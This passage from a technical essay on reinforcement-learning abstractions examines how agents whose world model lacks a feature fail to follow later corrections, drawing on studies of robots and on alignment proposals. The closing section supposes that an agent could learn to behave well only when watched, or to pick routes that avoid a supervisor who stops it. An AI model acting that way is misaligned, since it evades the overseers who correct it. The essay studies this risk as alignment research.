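Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim instead for abstract states that are Markov, meaning that each one predicts the next abstract state and the reward as well as the agent's whole history would. Careless merging of states breaks this property. In their example, an action taken from a merged state has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a particular group of states, but knowing the previous step makes the outcome certain.

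The Markov property alone doesn't protect any variable from being dropped. Without a reward to predict, an encoder that maps every image to the same point is Markov. The protection comes from the two training signals that Allen and colleagues use to approximate the property, inverse dynamics and a contrastive loss on real and false pairs of consecutive states.

The contrastive loss may also preserve information about things the agent can't influence. If the clock shows three in one image and seven in the next, the pair is probably false, so recording the clock helps the encoder tell real pairs from false ones. Efroni and colleagues describe this effect in HOMER, an earlier contrastive method that learns separate abstract states for different positions of the ducks. They count this as a failure because it wastes samples, but the separate states would help if a later reward depended on the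 ducks.

Allen and colleagues trained their encoder without any reward, on images of a 6 × 6 grid. Agents that then learned to navigate with it did as well as agents given a hand-designed description of the state. This is an easy case because navigation depends on the agent's position, which training encourages an encoder to keep with or without a reward. A reward tied to a background feature that changes regardless of what the agent does would have been a harder test.

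### Representations for every goal

Another way to avoid depending on one reward is to train for every goal the agent might have. Philippe Hansen-Estruch and colleagues introduced goal-conditioned bisimulation in 2022. It compares pairs of a state and a goal, and places two pairs close together if they call for analogous behaviour. Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, adapt it to recorded data without rewards by comparing actions where ordinary bisimulation compares rewards. They train an encoder $\psi$ so that

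$$\lVert\psi(s_i,g_i)-\psi(s_j,g_j)\rVert_1\approx\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert_1+\gamma\,\lVert\psi(s'_i,g_i)-\psi(s'_j,g_j)\rVert_2,$$

where $a_i$ is the recorded action and $s'_i$ the state that followed it.

On an open field, walking three metres east takes the same actions wherever the agent starts. The encoder can therefore merge all pairs of start and goal that have the same displacement, keeping the displacement and dropping the location. The bisimulation for the gap between two cars also dropped their location, so it couldn't be used for a reward based on stopping at an exit. Here the exit can be the goal, so the agent needs only its displacement from the exit. The approach suits any task that consists of reaching a state. It doesn't suit rewards for holding a steady speed or for avoiding wet floors on the way, because these don't depend only on reaching a particular state.

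Abbasfar and colleagues build skills on top of this encoder, each of which moves the agent in one direction through the learned space. They add another encoder to stop the skills from memorising a maze. It merges states in which the same action has similar effects, and the skills receive only its output. A skill therefore gets the same input in two corridors with open floor ahead, wherever they are in the maze.

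They compare this with HILP, an earlier method whose skills see the full state. They cite a 2025 finding by Sobal and colleagues that HILP does badly in new mazes. For the comparison, they froze the skills of a simulated four-legged robot and trained a controller to choose among them, rewarding it only for completing the task.

| Skills | Success on new tasks | Success in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
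| HILP | 71.7% | 44.9% |
| Full method of Abbasfar and colleagues | 66.4% | 83.9% |
| The same, with Hansen-Estruch's representation | 0% | 0% |

The middle column is the closest to a change of reward alone. Discarding the maze's layout brought no benefit in that column, since the difference between 71.7 and 66.4 per cent is within the margin of error. It helped when the maze changed, which is a change in dynamics. The zeros in the last row come from swapping one part of a larger system, so they aren't a fair test of the 2022 method.

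The controller received the robot's full state. If it had received only the merged states, it couldn't have distinguished one corridor from another and would have had trouble reaching any particular goal. The method can discard location from the skills because the controller still has that information.

Even this much abstraction can hurt when the raw state is already simple. Abbasfar and colleagues also tested their method's skills in new mazes, using a planner and no further training. When the agent was a point with two coordinates, their method succeeded in 34 to 53 per cent of attempts, while a goal-reaching method that planned on the raw coordinates succeeded in 72 to nearly 100 per cent. With the four-legged robot, their method beat the goal-reaching method by at least 12 percentage points in every test.

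### Training on many rewards

A designer can also train a representation on many rewards instead of one. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with MR.Q, an agent that learns values directly and doesn't plan. Its encoder also learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends. They trained MR.Q on 200 tasks, including locomotion, manipulation, navigation and arcade games, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 28 new tasks. They compared it with Newt, which plans with a learned world model and had trained on the same 200 tasks.

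Before fine-tuning, MR.Q's average normalised score on the new tasks was 0.13 and Newt's was 0.09. After 200,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55. So even training with 200 rewards produced agents that could do little on a new task without fine-tuning, though they adapted quickly.

These results don't show how much the variety of rewards contributed, because both agents had the same variety. An encoder trained on one task and then tested on the same 28 would provide the missing comparison, ideally with both encoders frozen.

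One measurement suggests that the prediction losses, rather than the number of rewards, are a source of richer features. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained a version of MR.Q without its encoder on the same groups of tasks. In a group of 12 tasks, describing 95 per cent of the variation in the features took 89 components with the encoder and 21 without it. In a group of 6 tasks, it took 66 and 15. However, the version without an encoder received the raw state directly, so its narrower features don't mean that its input lacked information.

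In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) make a theoretical case for using many tasks. They study networks that predict functions of hidden variables, not agents that earn rewards. They write every variable as a string of bits with values of 1 or −1, so any function of the bits is a sum of products. The function's degree is the number of bits in its longest product, so $x_1x_2+x_3$ has degree 2. They assume that training favours solutions whose parts have the lowest total degree.

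For a single task, solving it directly never costs more than first recovering the hidden variables and then computing the answer from them. With many tasks, the network pays for the shared representation only once. If there are $d$ hidden bits and representation $\Phi$ lowers the degree of task $h_i$ by $\deg(h_i\mid\Phi)$, the shared solution is cheaper whenever

$$\sum_i \deg(h_i\mid\Phi)>d^2.$$

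With 10 hidden bits, for example, 51 tasks that each become simpler by 2 would be enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer tasks might do.

A task that becomes no simpler adds nothing to this sum, so the number of tasks matters less than what they depend on. Fifty rewards for different positions of door A give a network no reason to represent door B. This agrees with Vakalis's probes, which found one more coordinate for each independent target, and with the 2006 rule of keeping every variable that some source task needed. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that some architectures make the hidden variables harder to recover, so the result also depends on the network's design.

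### The cost of keeping more

Keeping more information can slow learning, and in the 2024 causal study the size of this effect depended on the task. On Walker, a simple task, an agent that saw the full state, including all 40 useless variables, learned about as fast as the others, and almost every method reached the top score within 20,000 episodes. In the tool task, the robot has to fetch a tool, use it to pull a block closer, then put the block in a box. After 40,000 episodes, the agent with the full state had learned only to grasp the tool. An agent given exactly the right variables learned fastest on every task.

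Methods that learn from images usually retain more information by reconstructing the input, which works less well when little of the image matters to the task. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) argue that standard benchmarks hide this weakness because the robot fills most of the frame and the background stays still. They don't rely on the reward alone either, because they consider it too weak a signal to produce a rich enough representation.

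Islam and Huber modify DreamerV3, the reconstruction-based world model that Vakalis also used. Their method divides the image into patches, gives each patch an attention value between 0 and 1, and scales the patch's brightness by that value before the image reaches the encoder. The decoder has to reconstruct only the dimmed image. A penalty proportional to average attention encourages the model to ignore patches. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and, for example, 64 patches, raising one patch's attention from 0 to 1 adds about 0.0016 to the loss. The penalty alone would favour ignoring the whole image, so they add an inverse-dynamics loss that keeps attention on whatever reveals the robot's actions.

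The modified model performed about as well as DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and consistently better when the images contained distractions. The experiments tested robustness to distraction, where attention went, and which components mattered, but they didn't test a change of reward.

The design would make it hard to adapt to some changes of reward. Because the mask comes before the encoder, a new policy can't recover what the mask has removed, however much of the encoder's output it uses. The model also computes its attention values from its previous latent state, before it processes the new image. If a warning light comes on in a patch with an attention value of 0.02, the encoder receives the light at 2 per cent of its brightness, and nothing in the new image can raise that value until the next step. An ordinary reconstruction loss would penalise this omission slightly, but here the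 decoder's target contains almost none of the light.

How much discarding helps also depends on the kind of distraction. An encoder that discards distractions as mild as the greyscale videos Luo and colleagues tested loses information for little gain. A designer should measure how much keeping a variable hurts performance on the actual task before dropping it.

### Choosing without knowing the next reward

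If the designer can list the variables that future rewards will depend on, the safe choice that takes the least effort is to train the model to predict each of them. If the designer knows only that future tasks will involve moving things, causal dynamics or multi-step inverse dynamics is a better fit, as long as the model gets information about things like traffic lights and clocks some other way. With a shared dynamics model and a separate list of variables for each task, the designer can postpone deciding which variables to keep, but so far this requires someone to have already divided the state into variables.

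If even that is uncertain, the most useful precaution may be to store the raw observations. An uncompressed colour image of 64 × 64 pixels takes 12,288 bytes, so a million of them take about 12 gigabytes. With the images and actions on disk, the designer can train a compact encoder for the current task and a different one later, which stored latent states wouldn't allow.

The stored images must also contain the relevant events. If the robot never touched door B, a million images may show it only shut, and a new encoder will have no examples of it moving. Some reward-free exploration before or during the original task would fill that gap, but it would take time that the robot could have spent earning its reward. The designer must also be able to score the old images under the new reward. This is easy if the reward depends on the angle of a visible door, but if it depends on how heavy the door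 feels, the robot will have to go back and push it.

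## Correcting or redirecting an agent whose model omits the relevant feature

Stored images help a designer who has time to train a new encoder. Someone who wants to correct a working robot usually wants it to change at once, using the world model it already has. The argument that this can fail has four steps:

1. With a frozen encoder, the agent can act on a new objective only through distinctions that its latent state makes.
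2. An encoder shaped by the old reward may give the same latent state to situations that the new objective treats differently.
3. A reward predictor, a constraint or a goal defined on the latent state then treats those situations alike.
4. The agent's predictions treat them alike too, so it can't foresee which of its actions will violate the correction.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from steps 1 and 2. Step 1 stops being true once the encoder can learn again. Step 2 is an empirical claim, and how often it holds depends on the training signal.

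### A robot that can't tell wet floors from dry ones

Suppose a delivery robot was trained with reward only for speed. It drives equally fast on wet and dry floors, so wetness never affected its reward, and its encoder represents both kinds of floor identically. If wet floors had slowed it down, distinguishing them from dry ones would have helped predict reward. The robot can take a 40-second route or a 50-second route, and every morning a cleaner mops one of them at random. The robot leaves dirty tracks on wet floors, so its owner tells it to avoid wet floors.

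A robot that could see the difference would take the dry route every day and average 45 seconds. This one can't comply, because if it takes the short route with probability $p$, it crosses a wet floor with probability $p/2+(1-p)/2$, which is 1/2 for any $p$.

The owner might train a new reward predictor on the latent state, with a penalty equal to 100 seconds for each wet crossing. Each route incurs the penalty on half the days, so the predictor learns an average penalty of 50 seconds for both. The totals are then 90 seconds for the short route and 100 for the long one, so the robot still takes the short one. Raising the penalty to 1,000 seconds makes the totals 540 and 550, and the robot's choice stays the same.

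A constraint does no better. If the owner forbids any route with more than a 10 per cent risk of a wet floor, both routes break the rule and the robot stays where it is. If the limit is 60 per cent, both are allowed.

The result can also look like success. Suppose the cleaner mops the short route on seven days out of ten while the owner collects the training data. The predicted penalties are now 70 for the short route and 30 for the long one, which brings their totals to 110 and 80, so the robot switches to the long route for good. The owner sees far fewer wet crossings and may conclude that the robot has learned to avoid wet floors, when it has only learned to avoid the short route. If the cleaner's habits reverse, the robot will cross a wet floor on seven days out of ten while still predicting three.

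The robot predicts the same penalty whether the floor ahead is wet or dry, so it can't warn anyone or ask for help when the floor is wet. The owner can still detect the problem from the predictor's errors. In the original case, it predicts 50 for every trip, while the true penalty is always 0 or 100.

### People correcting a robot arm

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people physically corrected a robot. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot arm a short, handwritten list of features a person might care about, such as the distance between its hand and the table. They then asked people to correct the robot's behavior on a feature missing from the list. Because the researchers chose which features to leave out, the experiments test what happens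 when a feature is missing, not whether reward training removes it.

The robot plans a path by minimising a weighted sum of its features. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path the person wanted and updates its weights:

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi(x_R)$ is the feature totals along the planned path, $\Phi(x_D)$ is the totals along the path after the push, and $\alpha$ is the size of the update. If a person pushes the arm down, the arm's total distance from the table falls, the weight on that distance rises, and later paths stay lower.

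In one example, a person wanted the cup upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. Pushes meant to turn the cup also changed the arm's height, and the robot treated those changes as evidence of how much table distance mattered. Its weight on table distance moved away from the correct value, and its path began to oscillate. The correction therefore failed and also worsened behaviour the person had not meant to change.

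To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how well its features explained each push. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)},$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose only downward force changes the distance from the table. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives a difference of $9.25-9=0.25$. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives $25-9=16$, so the robot's confidence is 64 times lower. So much wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes its weights.

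Twelve people tried the robot with and without this estimate. When the feature they were correcting was on the list, the two versions performed about equally well. When it was missing, the version with the estimate ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants noticed less unintended learning. They reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. The estimate limits the harm from corrections the robot can't represent, but it doesn't enable the robot to follow them.

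Detection also fails when a known feature happens to fit. In another experiment, people guided the arm while keeping a coffee cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some people's movements also kept the cup away from the laptop, and from one such movement the robot inferred with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop. When other people moved the cup over the laptop, the robot's confidence was correctly low. The robot that avoids the short route makes the same kind of mistake, and only more varied evidence would expose it.

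Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as robots consider more possible objectives, because one of them will nearly always fit a single correction. Similarly, a neural network that predicts reward from several hundred latent components can probably fit a handful of corrections even if no component represents what the person cares about. The estimate can also give false alarms. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. The robot was unsure after a single demonstration even though it had the right feature, but all 12 demonstrations together were enough to make it confident.

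### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot responds to low confidence by asking for feature traces. In a trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away.

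A small neural network $\phi$ then learns the feature from pairs of states along each trace. It models the probability that state $s$ has more of the feature than state $s'$ as

$$P(s>s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which $s$ came first. A small amount of human effort therefore provides a lot of training data. The traces had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. Ten of them give 7,410, plus 90 more pairs that train the network to treat all the starting points alike and all the end points alike. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the original correction, which it can now use to set the weight.

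The researchers compared this with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In three tasks, each with one feature missing, feature traces gave a more accurate reward at every amount of data. The robot's paths between 100 random start and goal pairs were also better. Twelve people new to the method taught features in simulation, and their features were much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. However, the researchers told them which features to teach. In real use, people would have to work out what was missing, and some features, such as comfort, would be hard to demonstrate this way.

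*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from complete demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how the features combine.

The robot arm's list of reward features was incomplete, but it learned the new feature from the positions of all its joints and of the objects around it, 27 numbers in all. The delivery robot lacks this advantage. Its owner could drive it out of a puddle to show it what "wet" means, but if the new network reads only the frozen latent state, the two ends of the trace differ only in location, so the network learns where today's puddle is. If the puddles are in many different places, location stops helping too, and the network can do no better than assign each pair a probability of 1/2, for an average loss of about 0.69. The owner could at least tell from that loss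 that the latent state doesn't contain the feature.

Even with the full state available, the researchers found it surprisingly difficult to train a network to learn the feature from positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They therefore report results for networks that received only one or the other. They have not tested the method on images.

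### Terrain that never appeared in training

Human corrections arrive after something has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to make a robot cautious in advance. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She forgets about lava, which doesn't occur in the training environment. The robot treats her reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a complete definition of it. If $w$ is a possible set of true reward weights, its probability after seeing the written reward is

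$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals it produces in training, $\beta$ the assumed skill of the designer, and $Z(w)$ a normalising term. Nothing in training touches lava, so the weight on lava affects neither $\tilde\phi$ nor $Z(w)$. The robot's belief about that weight stays as broad as it was at the start.

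The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, and crossing one square of lava would save steps worth 3. Crossing is worth 3 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. But its worst-case value is −7, so this robot goes around.

In the grid world, lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. Robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no explicit lava feature and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square, provided the reward was a function of those measurements.

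The results were much worse when the robot first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on the class. Lava had no class of its own, so the classifier put each lava square into one of the others, sometimes "target". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot had to infer both a reward and its uncertainty about that reward from behaviour planned using these classes. The classifier is a small example of an abstraction made for the old task. When it labels lava as a target, a robot that relies on the label has no separate lava weight to be uncertain about.

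Inverse Reward Design could make things worse for the delivery robot, which crossed wet floors throughout its training. If the designer could have penalised this and didn't, the method would count the omission as evidence that wet floors are acceptable. It protects against things the designer never encountered, but not against things that were common in training and that nobody thought to mention.

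Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest that it should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. They also don't expect good results if the set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one. For example, if the grid world encoded terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values would be unlikely to match what the designer wants.

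### Changing the target of an internal search

Another proposal, from AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), is to change the objective inside the network itself. It assumes very good interpretability tools, meaning methods for finding out what the parts of a trained network represent and compute. The designer finds the network's internal concept of the desired target, such as what the user intends, and the part of the network that searches for plans. The designer then rewires the search to aim at that concept.

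This requires the network to contain a general search process that can pursue different targets and to have a concept of the new target. Wentworth bases the second assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds roughly that many different learning systems will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful.

Reward-shaped abstraction directly challenges the second assumption, because which distinctions are useful depends on the training signal as well as the world. A robot rewarded only for speed doesn't need to distinguish wet floors from dry ones. The designer looking for a "wet floor" concept would find either nothing or something correlated with it, such as "short route".

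Wentworth expects that the designer will often have to build the target out of the network's existing concepts, and that some targets will be easier to express this way than others. That could work for the delivery robot. The cleaner can block a corridor and slow the robot, so it is useful for the robot's model to track the cleaner's position. "Any corridor where the cleaner has been this morning" would be a good definition of a wet floor. But the model would also need to store where the cleaner was an hour ago, which no longer affects speed.

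The search process may also depend on the old goal. Good search programs save time by using rules about which plans are worth considering, and many of these rules suit only one objective. A search can rely heavily on such rules. In experiments on MuZero by He and colleagues, planning mostly failed without the policy network's suggestions. But some rules carry over to new goals. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for a route planner whatever the destination. A redirected search therefore loses less if more of its skill comes from general rules.

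Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also warns that a target may stop working if the network's concepts change as it learns. He argues in the method's defence that a failure of either assumption would also undermine many rival proposals, and might mean that the system isn't very dangerous. The second point is weaker for narrow systems. The delivery robot can be very good at crossing a wet floor without having a concept of one, and a more powerful agent could likewise be effective in ways that cause harm it doesn't represent.

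### Theorems about capable agents

One reply to this argument is that an agent capable enough to matter must already have a good world model. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result of this kind in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They showed that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which variables influence which and how strongly. The proof covers decisions that don't alter the variables on which the reward depends.

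This result is strong, but it guarantees a model of only the causal ancestors of the agent's reward. If a delivery robot copes with crowds, broken lifts and new floor plans, it must know a lot about everything that affects its speed, but the theorem doesn't imply that it knows anything about wet floors.

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, about agents that can pursue many goals. Its proof shows how to extract the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens door B 70 per cent of the time. A researcher asks the agent to choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, opening the door at most $k$ times or opening it more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as the researcher raises $k$, the agent switches from the second goal to the first at about 70. The researcher can estimate the probability from this switching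 point, and the estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent gets closer to optimal.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, the dynamics are fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires the agent to be competent at goals with many steps. Under these conditions, the agent's world model covers every transition in the environment, including those that involve door B or a wet floor. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

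But an agent meets these conditions only if it can already pursue goals about wet floors, and such an agent doesn't have the missing-feature problem. The theorem doesn't show that an agent trained for a single reward, however skilled, will have the features that a later correction requires. The two results therefore limit the argument to narrower agents but don't refute it.

### Features lost, unused or ignored

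Many agents now start from a model pretrained on broad data, and this pretraining encourages the model to learn about wet floors long before anyone rewards it for speed. This is the best practical reply to step 2. The reply is incomplete, because a model can fit its data well and still use different categories from the people who will correct it. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 analysis of when networks learn world models starts from a known result that data alone can't identify the hidden variables behind them, since other variables can fit equally well. Their proof about training on many tasks describes one way around this.

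Further training on speed alone might then remove wetness from the model or leave it unused. A bisimulation loss would push the network to remove it. A value loss wouldn't, but changes that improve speed may still damage the feature by accident. To check a particular system, a researcher can fit one probe for wetness before the further training and a new one afterward, using the same images both times.

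The answer matters because a missing feature and an unused one need different repairs, and both differ from a third case, in which the robot represents the correction and doesn't follow it. All three robots drive across the wet floor. A new reward predictor, trained on the frozen latent state with a penalty of 100 for wet crossings, helps to tell them apart:

| Fault | New predictor's output for a trip | Repair |
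|---|---|---|
| The latent state omits wetness | 50, wet or dry | Train the encoder again |
| The latent state contains wetness, but the old reward predictor ignores it | 100 if wet, 0 if dry | Plan with the new predictor |
| The robot's own predictor is already correct, but the robot still takes the wet route | 100 if wet, 0 if dry | Change what the planner or policy aims for |

Only the third robot could foresee that it would violate the correction. Mistaking the first robot for the third would lead a designer to increase the penalty, which can't help a robot that doesn't register wetness. The opposite mistake would lead the designer to improve the third robot's encoder, which won't help because that robot already predicts the penalty and accepts it.

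Vakalis distinguishes features a model lacks because no training signal could have supplied them from features that were available but the model didn't retain. An object's colour is visible in every image, while friction shows only in how things move over time. If the robot's camera can't pick up a thin film of water, retraining the encoder won't help unless something else reveals the water, such as a moisture sensor or a wheel that slips.

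### Leaving something out on purpose

A designer may want an agent's model to omit something. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should pay more attention to AI systems that avoid modelling humans. One of their reasons is that people's judgement of a system's work is a weaker check if the system can optimise against a model of that judgement.

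The mathematics of abstraction partly supports this idea. If an encoder merges states where a supervisor is watching with states where nobody is, the agent can't behave well only when watched, so tests under supervision also show how it behaves alone. It also can't plan to distract the supervisor or wait for them to leave.

The same merger also makes the agent harder to correct. An agent that doesn't represent its supervisor can't ask for permission, notice a raised hand or predict an objection to its plan. The supervisor would have to control it from outside, for example with a switch that cuts the power.

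Using the switch could lead the agent to start representing the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor stops the delivery robot whenever it enters a wet corridor. Each stop delays the robot, so the supervisor is now a causal ancestor of the speed reward. If the encoder is still learning, this gives it a training signal to separate states in which the supervisor is nearby from those in which they aren't. The robot might learn only that delays happen in certain places at certain times, without any general concept of a person, but that would be enough for it to choose routes on which nobody stops it.
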